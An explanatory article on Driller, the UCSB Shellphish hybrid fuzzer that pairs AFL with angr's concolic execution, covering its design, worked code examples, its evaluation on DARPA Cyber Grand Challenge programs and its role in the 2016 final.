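# Driller: Shellphish's 2016 system combining fuzzing and concolic execution

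## The contest and the problem Driller was built to solve

Driller searches compiled programs for bugs without needing their source code. It combines two older techniques, fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing runs a program at high speed on random variations of known inputs and watches for crashes. Symbolic execution is far slower. It treats the input as a set of unknowns and solves for the values that would lead the program down a given path. Driller fuzzes by default and uses symbolic execution only when the fuzzer has stopped finding new code. In *Driller*, a paper for the NDSS security conference in February 2016, Stephens, Grosen and colleagues reported that the system crashed 77 of 126 test programs. All nine authors worked at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and belonged to Shellphish, a hacking team based in the university's computer security laboratory.

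Hybrid fuzzing, or hybrid testing, combines fuzzing with symbolic execution, and for some years Driller was the standard example. *SAVIOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a later hybrid fuzzer, called Driller the "de facto implementation of hybrid testing" and used it to explain the whole approach. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) still singles out Driller's central rule, which is to start the slower concolic execution when the fuzzer stops making progress, as an important architectural pattern.

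### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The idea for Driller came out of the Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC), a competition held in 2015 and 2016 by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. It tested whether machines could find, prove and patch software flaws without human help. According to DARPA (2015), 104 teams registered and 28 reached the qualifying event in June 2015, where each team's machine had 24 hours to work through 131 programs. Seven teams went on to the final, each with $750,000 to prepare for it.

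The rules of the qualifying event were less strict than those of the final. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) explains that people could start, watch and restart their machines, but could not pass on anything they learned from the programs. To prove a flaw, a machine only had to produce an input that crashed the program, not take control of it. The score also depended on patches, which had to stop the organisers' own attacks without slowing the program much. One of the teams that crashed the most programs failed to qualify because its patches performed badly.

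DARPA announced that the teams had together fixed all 590 flaws the organisers knew of. *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), by Legitimate Business Syndicate, the group that ran the host contest at DEF CON, reports that the teams found flaws in more than 99 of the 131 programs. The second figure is the better guide to how hard the bugs were to find, because a machine could harden a program with a general patch without learning where the bug was.

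The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA wrote for the contest. It had seven system calls (requests a program makes to the operating system), while Linux has more than 300. These calls let a program end itself, send data, receive data, wait for data, allocate memory, free memory and obtain random numbers. DECREE had no file storage.

That difference matters a great deal to symbolic execution, which simulates a program step by step with unknowns in place of data instead of running it on the real machine. Whenever the program asks the operating system for something, the simulation needs a hand-written model of the response, and seven models are far less work to write than three hundred. DECREE also had no stored files, so a tool had much less hidden state to track between actions. In Phrack's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017), the team's own account of the contest, many members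 name DECREE as the biggest single factor that made the challenge feasible. The programs were otherwise ordinary 32-bit x86 machine code from a standard compiler, with complex protocols and large input spaces. Success on DECREE is therefore decent evidence of how well a tool explores code, but weak evidence of how well it would handle Linux. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) makes the related point that Driller relies on the two tools underneath it to model the operating system and inherits whatever they model badly.

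Shellphish's laboratory was too busy to apply for DARPA's funded track, so the team entered through the track open to anyone. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues recall that they did not work on their entry until about two and a half weeks before the qualifying event. They then built a bug finder that combined American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a popular free fuzzer by Michal Zalewski, with angr, the laboratory's own framework for analysing compiled programs. The bug finder was unstable and, according to the Phrack account, often crashed. It still crashed 42 of the contest programs and protected 49, and the patches ran well enough to put Shellphish among the seven finalists.

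The team used the prize money to build the machine that took third place in the August 2016 final. First, though, its members spent some months on basic research, and the Driller paper dates from this period. So the paper describes a reworked version of the system that had already competed, and its developers had by then seen the contest programs.

### What a fuzzer can and cannot guess

A fuzzer starts with one or more inputs, changes them at random (flipping bits, inserting or copying pieces) and runs the program on each result. If the changes are made blindly, most of these runs are wasted. AFL improves on this by tracking which parts of the program each input reaches. It divides the program into basic blocks, which are pieces of code that run straight through without branching, and records each ordered pair of blocks that run one after the other, called a state transition. When an input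 causes a transition that no earlier input caused, AFL keeps it and gives it priority for further mutation. This gradually moves the search deeper into the program without requiring a model of what the program does.

To keep loops from producing too many paths, AFL groups repetition counts by powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and considers one path from each group for breeding. A loop that can run a thousand times then yields about ten distinct cases instead of a thousand.

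For many programs this is enough. In the slides for their conference talk, Stephens and colleagues use a toy program that accepts any number above 10 and below 100. The fuzzer tries 1, 593, 183, 4 and 498 before it finds 48, which works. They call this kind of input general because many values would work. A user's name is also general input, since a program will accept almost any name. A hash of that name, a fixed-length code that the program computes from it, is specific input because only one value is correct.

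Specific input defeats the fuzzer. The paper's example reads a four-byte number `x` and contains a single test:

```
if (x == 0x0123ABCD)
    vulnerable();
```

Four bytes can hold 2^32 values, about 4.3 billion, and only one of them reaches the bug. At an assumed thousand runs a second, a fuzzer guessing at random would make about 86 million guesses in a 24-hour contest and have about a 2 percent chance of finding that value. The odds don't depend on which constant the program checks for. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give the same odds for the test `x == 10`.

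AFL's feedback doesn't help here because every wrong value sends the program along the same path. AFL therefore treats a guess with three of its four bytes correct the same as one with none correct. Stephens and colleagues call a test like this a complex check, meaning one too specific for a mutating fuzzer to satisfy.

### What a solver can and cannot afford

Symbolic execution gets past the same test immediately. It leaves `x` unknown and interprets the program until it reaches the comparison, where it splits into two paths, one where `x` equals 0x0123ABCD and one where it does not. It passes the first condition to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions or reports that none exist, and the solver returns the number. Longer paths work the same way, with each branch adding a condition. Another toy program from the conference slides requires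 a number that is at least 10 and divisible by 1337, and the solver can return 1337.

Concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic") is a variant of symbolic execution that follows the path one actual input takes through a program. It records the condition at every branch and can then use the solver to find an input that would have gone the other way at any of them. An early example is *DART*, a 2005 tool by Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen that tested programs on random inputs, analysed how they behaved and generated new inputs to steer later runs.

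Both variants are slow. An engine that interprets code cannot match a processor that runs it, and the solver faces an NP-complete problem, meaning one of a class for which nobody knows a method that is quick in every case. But the more serious trouble is the number of paths. Each branch that depends on the input can double it, and the growth that results goes by the name of path explosion. Stephens and colleagues show it with a short recursive function, which in outline does this:

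```
count_from(i):
    if i == 100: return 0
    here = 1 if input[i] is "B", otherwise 0
    return here + count_from(i + 1)

if count_from(0) == 25: crash
```

One example program reads 100 bytes and crashes if exactly 25 of them are the letter B. A person can see immediately which inputs crash it, but a symbolic engine splits every path in two at each byte, depending on whether that byte is a B. After 100 bytes it has up to 2^100 states, roughly 10^30. About one in five million of them contains exactly 25 Bs, but the engine has to reach the end of a path to find out. "Driller: Augmenting Fuzzing Through Selective Symbolic Execution" argues that techniques for merging similar paths postpone this explosion but don't prevent it.

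A fuzzer has an easier time because it tracks only how often the comparison succeeds, not where the Bs are, and treats an input with more successes than before as progress. The Driller paper bases this claim on how AFL works and gives no timings. Its description of the loop groups suggests a complication. Because 16 and 25 successes fall in the same group, the fuzzer would have to get from 16 to 25 by luck, as the steps in between would not count as progress. Still, adding a few letters is a much easier search than exploring 2^100 states.

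### Earlier combinations, and the claim to novelty

The two examples show opposite failures, and real programs contain both kinds of code. Stephens and colleagues describe a program that reads a command name, compares it with a list, and passes the rest of the input to the code for that command. A fuzzer will rarely generate a valid command name. A symbolic engine finds the names easily but then has too many paths to explore in the code that handles the parameters, where a fuzzer would do well. Stephens and colleagues picture such a program as a set of compartments separated by complex checks. Fuzzing explores the inside of a compartment with little computation, and the solver finds input that passes the check into the next one.

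Others had combined fuzzing and concolic execution before Driller. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to Majumdar and Sen's *Hybrid Concolic Testing* (2007), whose method ran random tests until they stopped making progress, switched to concolic execution to reach an unexplored part of the program, and then returned to random testing. Driller alternates in much the same way, though the Driller paper does not list the work among its 31 references. Unlike AFL, the earlier method's random testing did not keep and mutate inputs that reached new code.

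In 2008 Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, in *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing*, set out the method of SAGE, a Microsoft tool. SAGE records a run of the program on a well-formed input, collects the conditions along the path, negates them one by one, and solves each altered set to get a new input. Despite the word "fuzz" in the title, the solver produces the new inputs. Ognawala, Petrovska and Beckers (2017), in *An Exploratory Survey of Hybrid Testing Techniques Involving Symbolic Execution and Fuzzing*, classed this approach as a form of symbolic execution for that reason, and found only nine true hybrids among 77 papers. All nine date from 2010 to 2016, and Driller is one of them. (Majumdar and Sen's method is missing from the list, so the count says something about definitions and search terms as well as about the field.)

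Another of the nine is Brian Pak's 2012 master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. Pak reversed the order of the steps, starting with a limited symbolic exploration to find points near the start of the program, which the thesis calls frontier nodes. A fuzzer then generates random inputs, each constrained to pass through one of those points. This spreads the fuzzing over different early paths. Stephens and colleagues object that it doesn't help with complex checks deeper in the program, because path explosion keeps the symbolic stage from reaching them. TaintScope, a tool from 2010, had dealt with one kind of deep check by detecting checksum tests and removing them so that the fuzzer could continue. However, a crash in the altered program may not occur in the real one, so someone has to check which crashes are real.

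The Driller paper claims as its own the insight that symbolic execution is best used to get from one compartment to the next. It argues that tools like SAGE negate condition after condition and use a slow solver to produce variations within a compartment, most of which a fuzzer would have found with very little computation. Driller leaves those variations to AFL. It traces only the inputs that AFL has marked as interesting, fixing the input bytes to the fuzzer's values so that each trace follows a single path, and it solves only for transitions that AFL has not produced.

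This claim is narrower than a claim to have invented hybrid fuzzing, and it is better supported. Switching techniques when progress stops was Majumdar and Sen's idea, and negating a branch condition to get a new input was already routine. Driller's contribution was its way of choosing which branches to send to the solver. This took little extra computation because AFL already recorded every transition it had seen. Chen and colleagues, who had no stake in the claim, likewise credit Majumdar and Sen with the idea itself and Driller with combining fuzzing and concolic execution more coherently than its predecessors.

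## How Driller passes work between the fuzzer and the solver

AFL and angr exchange saved inputs. AFL saves the inputs that reach new code, angr traces them and generates new ones, and AFL then mutates those. Stephens and colleagues left AFL's logic unchanged, so most of the design concerns when to call angr and what to have it solve.

### One full cycle

Driller can begin without any sample inputs, though good ones speed up the early fuzzing. AFL runs the program inside QEMU, an emulator that translates machine code one basic block at a time, so AFL can record transitions between blocks without the source code. For each transition, AFL computes a slot number from the two blocks' addresses and increments the counter in that slot of a 64-kilobyte table. *Technical Details*, a document that AFL++ inherited from its predecessor AFL, gives the formula. Driller later uses the same table to identify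 transitions that AFL has not yet recorded.

When AFL gets stuck, Driller collects the inputs that AFL has marked as interesting, which are those that were first to cause some transition or first to put a loop into a new group of repetition counts. AFL uses the same rules to decide which inputs to keep in its queue, so in practice Driller takes the whole queue. According to the notes Shellphish published with the code, Driller traces every queued input it has not already traced. This can be a lot of work. According to the AFL++ project, the queue grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 entries for most programs, with only 10 to 30 percent kept because of a new transition and the rest because of a new loop count. Later researchers looked for better ways to choose which queued inputs to trace.

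angr then replays each input symbolically. It translates the machine code into VEX, a simpler intermediate language, and interprets that. Wherever the program could have taken a transition that AFL has never recorded, angr asks the solver for an input that takes it. It then carries on along the original path to the end, so one trace can produce several new inputs.

Driller passes the new inputs back through AFL's existing mechanism for sharing inputs between copies of itself. Several copies of AFL can work on one program, and each periodically runs the inputs in the others' queues and keeps those that produce new behaviour. AFL handles Driller's inputs the same way, so it tests every solution before adopting it, and a wrong one wastes little more than a single run.

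In a small example from the conference slides by Stephens and colleagues, AFL has the inputs "X" and "Y", and neither passes a comparison with "MAGIC". angr traces "X" as far as the comparison, and the solver returns "MAGIC". AFL mutates this into "MAGICY" and continues exploring the code behind the check.

The paper's longer example is a program that reads a configuration file and needs two rounds. In the first round, the solver supplies a magic number, a fixed value that must appear in the file. The fuzzer then explores the code behind that check until it gets stuck because it can't guess the command names. In the second round, the solver supplies two of the names, "crashstring" and "set_option", and the first leads directly to the bug. Driller repeats the cycle until it finds a crash.

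AFL keeps running while angr works and exchanges inputs as it goes, although the paper's description of control passing back and forth suggests that AFL stops. Jacopo Corbetta, one of Driller's developers, explained this on AFL's mailing list after Eißfeldt (2016) brought up the paper there in *'Driller' tool uses AFL*. Michal Zalewski, who wrote AFL, had pointed out earlier in the discussion that stopping and restarting a fuzzer can be very inefficient.

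### When the fuzzer counts as stuck

In the paper, AFL counts as stuck once it has made a number of mutations proportional to the input's length without finding a new state transition. This makes sense because AFL starts with systematic changes, such as flipping each bit in turn, which take longer on longer inputs.

Elsewhere, Stephens and colleagues describe a stuck fuzzer as one that has to "resort to random input mutation". Zalewski found this odd, since AFL normally mutates inputs at random. Corbetta agreed that "stuck" was probably a poor choice of word, and said it meant that AFL had not found new transitions "in quite a bit".

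The code that Shellphish released in 2016 instead starts angr when AFL's `pending_favs` count reaches zero. This is the number of favoured inputs that AFL has not yet fuzzed. AFL regularly selects a small set of favoured inputs that together cover every transition found so far, preferring short and fast ones. The notes accompanying the code say that better rules for starting angr probably exist.

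The paper's test measures how long AFL has gone without finding a new transition, while the released test measures how many favoured inputs AFL still has to fuzz. The two tests often give the same result, because a new transition usually produces a new favoured input, which raises that count. But either test can be met when the other is not.

Nagy (2015), in *Clarification on "favourites"*, asked on the AFL mailing list what the count meant. Zalewski answered that when it reaches zero, every favoured input has had one round of fuzzing, but many other inputs may have had none. AFL's display signals that further finds are unlikely only when the count of all unfuzzed inputs also reaches zero. Driller may therefore call the solver while AFL still has easy discoveries to make. This wastes some solver time but does no other harm, since AFL keeps running.

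On a large or slow program, the released test can instead call angr too late. Nagy reported on a group of fuzzers that had made 426 million runs in total and still had an average of 712 favoured inputs waiting each. Under the released test, none of them would have called angr yet, even if some had long been failing at a check that the solver could have passed in one attempt.

### Flipping a branch

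In a step called preconstraining, angr treats every byte of the input as an unknown before a trace begins, then adds a condition that fixes it to the value the fuzzer used, for example that the first byte equals "A". With every byte fixed, only one side of each branch is possible, so the trace follows exactly one path and path explosion cannot occur. According to the team's Phrack article, preconstraining also helps when a program computes a memory address from its input. The engine would normally need a slow call to the solver to find out where the address might point, but the fixed input allows only one address.

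The bytes remain unknowns underneath, and angr still records the condition that each branch puts on them. Write c1, c2 and so on for the conditions that held along the path. The procedure is then:

```
trace(input, seen):          # seen = transitions AFL has recorded
    for every byte i: add the preconstraint "byte i = its value in input"
    for each branch k along the input's path:
        if the other side of branch k is a transition not in seen:
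            drop the preconstraints
            solve  c1 AND ... AND c(k-1) AND NOT ck
            if a solution exists, save it as a new input
            restore the preconstraints
        keep ck and follow the input's own side of the branch
```

The new input reaches the same branch because it satisfies c1 to c(k-1), then goes the other way because it satisfies NOT ck. If the preconstraints stayed in place, the solver could never find such an input, because they allow only the original input, which satisfies ck.

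The released code does this with less switching. angr creates a separate state for the side of the branch that the input did not take, and removes the preconstraints from that state only. The main trace keeps its preconstraints, so they don't need to be restored. The code also records each new transition it solves for, to avoid solving for it again during the same trace. angr's documentation still lists this step as DrillerCore.

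While the preconstraints fix the value of every input byte, each path condition is automatically true, so a formula simplifier might delete it as redundant. If it did, the solver could return an input that doesn't follow the path once the preconstraints were removed. angr therefore keeps a separate list of the preconstraints and tags each one so that the simplifier does not use it to delete path conditions.

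Even with the input bytes fixed, the symbolic trace can follow a path the program never took if the model of a library or system function is missing or faulty. Shellphish warns users in its notes to expect such errors on programs built for systems other than DECREE.

Driller checks whether AFL has seen a transition by computing its slot with AFL's formula and looking in the table. It treats a transition with any recorded count as seen, so it never uses the solver to reach a new loop count. Two transitions can also share a slot. According to AFL++, 7 percent of transitions collide in a program with 10,000 branches, and 30 percent in one with 50,000. A fuzzer can then miss a new transition completely, according to *MapDensity.md*, a technical note on the table. In Driller, the collision also keeps the branch from being sent to the solver, which might have reached that transition.

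### The 25 letters and the number

Listing 5 in the paper combines the two problems from the start of this account, the count of letters and the fixed number. In outline, the program is:

```
read 100 bytes into x
read 4 bytes into magic
if x contains exactly 25 letters B:
    if magic == 0x42d614f8:
        vulnerable()
```

AFL handles the first test, which requires exactly 25 Bs among 100 bytes. About 2.4 × 10^23 arrangements satisfy it. AFL's loop groups help it work up towards that count, and then a mutation produces exactly 25 by chance. The program reaches the second test for the first time, and AFL saves the input because it triggered a new transition. AFL then gets stuck because it cannot guess `magic`.

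Suppose the saved input consists of 25 Bs, then 75 As, then "AAAA" where the number should be. angr starts with 104 preconstraints, one per byte. As it follows the path it collects these conditions:

| Part of the input | Preconstraints | Conditions from the path |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes 1 to 25 | each equals B | each equals B |
| Bytes 26 to 100 | each equals A | each is anything except B |
| The four bytes of `magic` | each equals A | together they differ from 0x42d614f8 |

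The test for 25 letters adds no condition of its own, because on this path the program's count is already a known number, 25.

At the test on `magic`, Driller finds that the branch the input did not take is a transition AFL has never recorded. It drops the 104 preconstraints and reverses the last condition. The solver now has to find 25 bytes equal to B, 75 bytes not equal to B, and a `magic` equal to 0x42d614f8, which it does immediately. The new input has Bs in the same 25 places, arbitrary other characters in the remaining 75, and the bytes F8 14 D6 42 at the end, because x86 processors store the lowest byte first. When AFL runs this input, the program crashes.

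The solver could not have supplied the letter count under these rules. If AFL had saved only an input with 24 Bs, the path conditions would fix which bytes are Bs, so every input that satisfied them would have exactly 24, and reversing the test for 25 would give a contradiction. Driller could get a 25th B only by reversing the condition on one of the other bytes, which it doesn't try because AFL has already recorded the transition for "this byte is a B". Following a single path avoids the 2^100 states, but it also limits the solver to the letter count in the fuzzer's input.

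### Exploration, memory and randomness

A solution often gets past only the beginning of a check. If a program compares a word letter by letter, reversing the first branch gives an input with the right first letter, which then fails at the second. AFL would get stuck again almost at once, and angr would have to retrace nearly the same path to gain one more letter. To avoid this, Driller explores symbolically for a short distance after each new transition. It follows every branch until it has covered a configurable number of basic blocks, and produces an input for each path it finds. This is ordinary symbolic execution, so without the limit on blocks the paths would multiply as usual. Stephens and colleagues call this step a small optimisation.

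angr also compromises on memory accesses whose addresses depend on the input, as when a program uses an input byte as an index into a table. It lets a read have an unknown address and represents the result as an expression covering the possible entries. For a write, it picks one valid address. If both could stay unknown, a program that repeatedly read and wrote at the same unknown index would make the conditions grow quadratically. Fixing the write address makes the engine miss some inputs. For example, it may miss one that would open the next branch by making the program write to a different address. The paper treats this limitation as necessary for analysing realistic programs.

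When random numbers make a program behave differently on each run, AFL cannot tell whether a new transition came from the input or from chance. Some programs also send the user a random number and continue only if the user sends it back, a pattern called challenge-response. A fuzzer that mutates stored inputs would fail this test on nearly every run.

Driller therefore removes the randomness while it searches. The emulator uses a fixed seed, so the challenge is always the same number, and either the fuzzer or the solver can find it once and reuse it. In the contest version that Phrack describes, DECREE's call for random numbers always returned constant values. This also made fuzzing faster because all runs were identical until the program first read input, so AFL could run the program to that point once and start every run from a copy.

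A crashing input found this way may not work on the real program, where the challenge changes. Driller traces the input again, treating the random values as unknowns, and looks for links between the program's output and the input it required. In the simplest case, the response must equal the bytes the program sent. Driller then writes an exploit specification that reads the challenge and sends it back instead of sending the fixed number. Phrack gives a harder example in which the correct response is the product of 6329 and 4291. Shellphish's final contest machine handled such cases by including a constraint solver in the exploit to calculate the response during the attack.

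### Two failures the developers admit

Stephens and colleagues describe two kinds of program on which the method fails. One compares a user's command with "first_cmd", "second_cmd" and "crash_cmd", using the same comparison function each time, and crashes if the command matches "crash_cmd".

AFL doesn't record which call led to the function, so the step from one matching letter to the next is the same transition for all three commands. Once AFL has recorded that transition for one command, Driller treats it as known and won't solve for it in the others. AFL has the same problem, even though it groups loop counts. Under those groups, a second or third matching letter should register as new the first time it happens, but the same count is no longer new when another command reaches it.

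The branch from the finished comparison to the crash is a new transition, and Driller tries to reverse it. The attempt fails for the same reason as trying to turn 24 letters into 25. If the traced input differed from "crash_cmd" in its first letter, the path conditions include that difference, and no input can both differ from the word and match it.

The short exploration step is the developers' partial remedy, since it may complete a whole word before the coverage record blocks further progress. In this program, it would help with at most one command. If Driller first solves for the "f" of "first_cmd", every path it explores from there begins with "f", so none can lead to "crash_cmd". In the paper, the developers call the remedy imperfect and suggest that Driller may ultimately need a better representation of program state than the one it takes from AFL.

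In the other failure, a hash protects the very bytes that the fuzzer needs to change:

```
read 10 bytes into command
read 4 bytes into user_hash
if user_hash != hash(command): exit
if command starts with "CRASH":
    if the next character is "!":
        path_explosion_function()
        if the character after that is "!": crash
```

The solver can pass the hash check without reversing the hash function, because it can choose a command, calculate its hash and put the result in `user_hash`. On later branches, the path conditions include the requirement that `user_hash` match the computed hash, so each new solution contains a correct hash.

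AFL has no such condition, so if it changes either the command or the hash, the two almost certainly no longer match. Nearly every mutated input therefore fails the first test. Each time the solver adds one more correct piece, AFL gets stuck again. Driller then works as a symbolic execution engine, and the fuzzer contributes almost nothing.

The paper concludes that Driller cannot get past `path_explosion_function` to the crash, but this depends on what the function does. With preconstraining, Driller follows a single trace through the function without path explosion, and could then reverse the last test. This fails only if the conditions collected inside the function rule out the second exclamation mark. In that case, Driller needs a different path through the function, which the fuzzer would normally find.

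As a remedy, the developers propose "semi-symbolic" inputs. The solver would pass AFL a set of conditions along with each new input, and AFL would generate only variations that satisfy them. For this program, AFL would have to recalculate the hash after every change to the command. Driller did not include this idea.

Most hash checks do less harm than this one, because AFL can still mutate any input that the hash does not cover, such as data the program reads afterwards. A milder form of the problem affects every program with several complex checks. AFL does not track which bytes the solver chose, so some of its runs change those bytes and fail checks that Driller had already passed. Stephens and colleagues expected this to slow the fuzzer as Driller got deeper into a program.

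## What the test on 126 contest programs showed

Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on the programs from the qualifying event. Five of the 131 consist of several binaries that communicate with one another, which Driller did not support, so the test covered the other 126. Each program ran until it crashed or 24 hours had passed, the same limit the contest teams had. They replayed every crash with the contest's testing tools to confirm that it also happened in the real contest environment.

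### Driller against each of its halves

The experiment had three runs. In the first, AFL ran alone with four processor cores per program. The developers had adapted its emulator to handle contest programs better.

In the second run, a symbolic execution engine explored each program from its entry point. It followed the design of Mayhem, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, and merged similar paths to delay path explosion. When the paths multiplied anyway, it favoured those that led deepest into the program.

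The third run used Driller. AFL again had four cores per program, and all the programs shared a pool of 64 more cores for concolic execution. Whenever a fuzzer got stuck, it sent its inputs to the pool, which processed them in order of arrival. Each trace could use at most one hour and 4 gigabytes of memory.

| Method | Programs crashed, out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Symbolic execution alone | 16 |
| AFL alone | 68 |
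| Driller | 77 |

These figures count programs that crashed, though the paper describes them as counts of vulnerabilities. Each run stopped at a program's first crash, and many contest programs contained several flaws.

Run separately, AFL crashed 68 programs and the symbolic engine crashed 16. They had 13 in common, so their pooled total is 71. Driller crashed all 71 and six more, for a total of 77. That is nine more than AFL alone, a gain of 13 percent. Stephens and colleagues give 12 percent, which is nine as a share of Driller's 77.

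AFL alone failed to crash 58 of the programs. On 17 of them, it was still finding new inputs when time ran out, so Driller did not call the solver. AFL got stuck on the other 41. The solver produced 101 new inputs for 13 of these, and nine of the 13 crashed after AFL mutated those inputs.

For the remaining 28 stuck programs, two thirds of the cases Driller was built for, the solver did not produce a single useful input. The paper does not break down the reasons. Some traces may have hit the limits on time or memory. In others, the conditions along the traced path may have ruled out the branch Driller was trying to reach, as in the examples with 24 letters and "crash_cmd". The first problem calls for more hardware and the second for a different design, so anyone trying to improve on Driller would need to know how common each one was.

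Driller passed more than one complex check in only four programs. Stephens and colleagues argue that the six extra crashes were deep and that many took several calls to the solver. That may well be true, but the evidence for the full cycle, in which the fuzzer and solver take turns going deeper into a program, comes from a handful of examples.

### How much code the solver opened up

The developers also measured where Driller's coverage came from in the 13 programs that the solver helped. They divided the state transitions that Driller found in each program into three groups and averaged the shares:

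| Source of the transition | Average share |
|---|---|
| AFL, before the first call to the solver | 28.4% |
| Concolic execution | 15.1% |
| AFL, after the solver had supplied inputs | 56.5% |

This is the paper's best evidence for the division of labour between the two techniques. The solver found few transitions itself, but AFL then used the solver's inputs to reach nearly four times as many. The last two rows together make up 71.6 percent of the transitions Driller found in these programs.

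The percentages are shares of the code that Driller reached, since the developers did not calculate how much code each program contained. A program in which Driller reached a tenth of the code therefore counts the same as one in which it reached nearly all of it. The table groups the transitions by when Driller found them. AFL might eventually have found some of the later ones without help, but it was unlikely to find those that required matching a 32-bit constant.

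The 13 programs are also the ones where the method worked. For a wider group, labeled "all binaries" in the paper, the shares are 84.2, 3.3 and 12.5 percent. If both sets of figures are plain averages, and the solver contributed nothing outside the 13, the wider group has about 59 programs, which is close to the 58 that AFL could not crash alone and far from the full 126. The solver's share would be even smaller across the whole benchmark.

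### One program, three calls to the solver

The paper follows one crash from start to finish. The program that crashes, listed as NRFIN_00017 in DARPA's public collection, tests electrical circuits. A client sends it a design, and it builds a model of how the parts connect.

AFL got stuck almost immediately, after reaching 58 basic blocks of start-up code. The program takes a 32-bit number that selects a mode. It accepts only 13980 to build a circuit or 809110 to examine one. Driller called the solver, which found both numbers.

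AFL soon got stuck at a check for another fixed number. The second call to the solver took it past that check and into a large compartment that parses the circuit design. Almost any input leads to further code there, and AFL found 271 more basic blocks without help.

The third call reached 74 further blocks, which add particular components to the circuit. One function there creates a circuit breaker and accepts only the model numbers 15 and 20, for 15 and 20 amps. With a valid breaker in the design, AFL could again explore code that takes general input. It varied the breakers until one triggered a bug caused by a missing input check. The whole process took about two and a quarter hours.

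Neither of the other runs crashed this program. AFL alone never got past the checks against fixed numbers, and the symbolic engine ran into path explosion almost immediately in the code that processes the input. NRFIN_00017, which someone else wrote, therefore contains both obstacles that Driller's developers had described in their toy examples. It is also a favourable case, because its checks compare input directly with constants, and such conditions are among the easiest for a solver.

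### Was the comparison fair?

AFL alone had four cores per program. Driller had the same four plus the shared pool of 64, and the developers did not give the AFL-only run any extra cores to match. If all 126 programs ran at the same time, the pool added 13 percent to the 504 cores they already had. But only the 41 stuck programs used the pool, so each got about one and a half extra cores on average.

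The imbalance hardly matters for a program like NRFIN_00017, because 50% more guesses at a number with 4.3 billion possible values would still almost certainly fail. It matters more for the 17 programs in which AFL was still making progress after 24 hours. With more cores, AFL might have crashed some of them, which would have narrowed the gap of nine.

The paper reports one run of each method. Fuzzing is random, so a second run could crash a slightly different set of programs. But chance is a poor explanation for the result, because nine programs crashed only under Driller and none crashed only under AFL. If the two methods were equally good and the runs independent, the probability that all nine would favor Driller would be 1 in 512. If the developers instead continued the same fuzzing run with the solver switched on, chance is an even less likely explanation. Repeated runs would mainly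 show whether the true gain is nearer to five programs or to twelve.

Standards for this kind of experiment came later. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every evaluation. They recommend comparing a new fuzzer with a good baseline on a suitable set of programs, running each fuzzer for at least 24 hours, and reporting the starting inputs. They also recommend many repeated runs with a statistical test, and prefer counting distinct known bugs to counting crashing inputs. Schloegel and colleagues (2024) examined 150 newer papers and found that many still ignored the advice on statistics.

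By these standards, the Driller experiment does well on its baseline, running time and number of programs. The contest programs also contain deliberately planted flaws, and Driller's developers checked that each crash was real. The experiment falls short on repeated runs and statistics, and the description of the set-up does not mention AFL's starting inputs. The developers of two later hybrid fuzzers, QSYM and DigFuzz, reran Driller on the same programs.

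Zalewski, AFL's author, raised a different objection in the mailing-list discussion that Eißfeldt started in March 2016. Zalewski called the contest programs "probably a legit benchmark" but not a first choice. AFL runs slowly inside an emulator, and he pointed out that emulation is neither its main use nor its strength. New bugs in real software that people had already fuzzed heavily would be stronger evidence for any tool.

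Corbetta replied for the developers that many of the programs were "decently complicated" and that DECREE kept most of what makes binaries hard to analyse, apart from shared memory. This answers the charge that the programs were toys, but it doesn't answer Zalewski's main point, because a program written for a contest has at least one bug by design and nobody has fuzzed it before. The experiment measures how quickly a tool finds bugs that are certainly there. The paper doesn't test whether Driller would find anything in software that AFL users had been testing for years.

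### The top-scoring team

According to the abstract, Driller found as many vulnerabilities, in the same time, as the top-scoring team of the contest's qualifying event. Stephens and colleagues do not name that team, but they write that it crashed 77 programs, significantly more than any other competitor. This is consistent with *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), in which the security company Trail of Bits reports that it crashed 65 of the 131 programs, the second-highest number. Lunge Technology's archive, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, has the submissions of the top 13 teams for readers who want to check the comparison in detail.

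The term "top-scoring" can mislead, because the score also counted patches, while Stephens and colleagues compare only crashes. Trail of Bits came second in crashes but ninth overall.

The Driller paper calls its comparison with the contest team "only indicative". The team had strict time limits and little or no room for error, while Driller's developers had longer to prepare and could refine their techniques as they went. The developers had also seen the programs, and Driller did not have to produce patches in the same 24 hours.

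The AFL run shows how much these advantages mattered. AFL alone crashed 68 programs, three more than the second-placed team managed with a fuzzer and two symbolic execution engines, and 26 more than Shellphish's unstable entry crashed in the contest. A fuzzer that ran reliably for 24 hours would therefore have closed most of the gap between Shellphish's 42 and the paper's 77 without the solver.

### Driller in the 2016 final

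Driller had a second public test in the August 2016 final, as the part of Shellphish's machine, Mechanical Phish, that looked for crashes. A crash no longer counted as proof of a flaw. Each machine had to take control of a program's registers or read secret data from its memory, while also defending its own copies of the programs against six opponents. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues describe a system of about 100,000 lines of code that ran without human help for ten hours on 64 servers provided by DARPA.

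The final had 82 challenges, some made up of several binaries. According to Phrack, Mechanical Phish found crashes that it classified as exploitable in more than 40 binaries, but generated exploits for only 15 challenges. Part of this gap came from a check accidentally left in the code, which stopped the machine from exploiting any challenge with several binaries. The team attributed the rest to scheduling faults that it had not managed to identify. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues add that their exploit generator relied on a fixed list of techniques and could not go back and prepare the program's memory before triggering a bug, as a human attacker would.

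Fifteen was still the most of any finalist, and the next best had 11. Chris Eagle wrote in a recap on the Dailydave mailing list that all seven machines together had proved flaws in 20 of the 82 challenges.

Mechanical Phish finished third, with 254,452 points to the winner's 270,042. The placing is a bad measure of how well it found bugs. Davidson, a member of the team that came second, ranked the finalists on each part of the score in the talk *A League of Extraordinary Machines*. Mechanical Phish was first in attack and second in defence, but fifth in availability, which measured whether a team's programs stayed online, worked correctly and ran fast. The winner, a contest version of Mayhem, was sixth in both attack and defence but first in availability.

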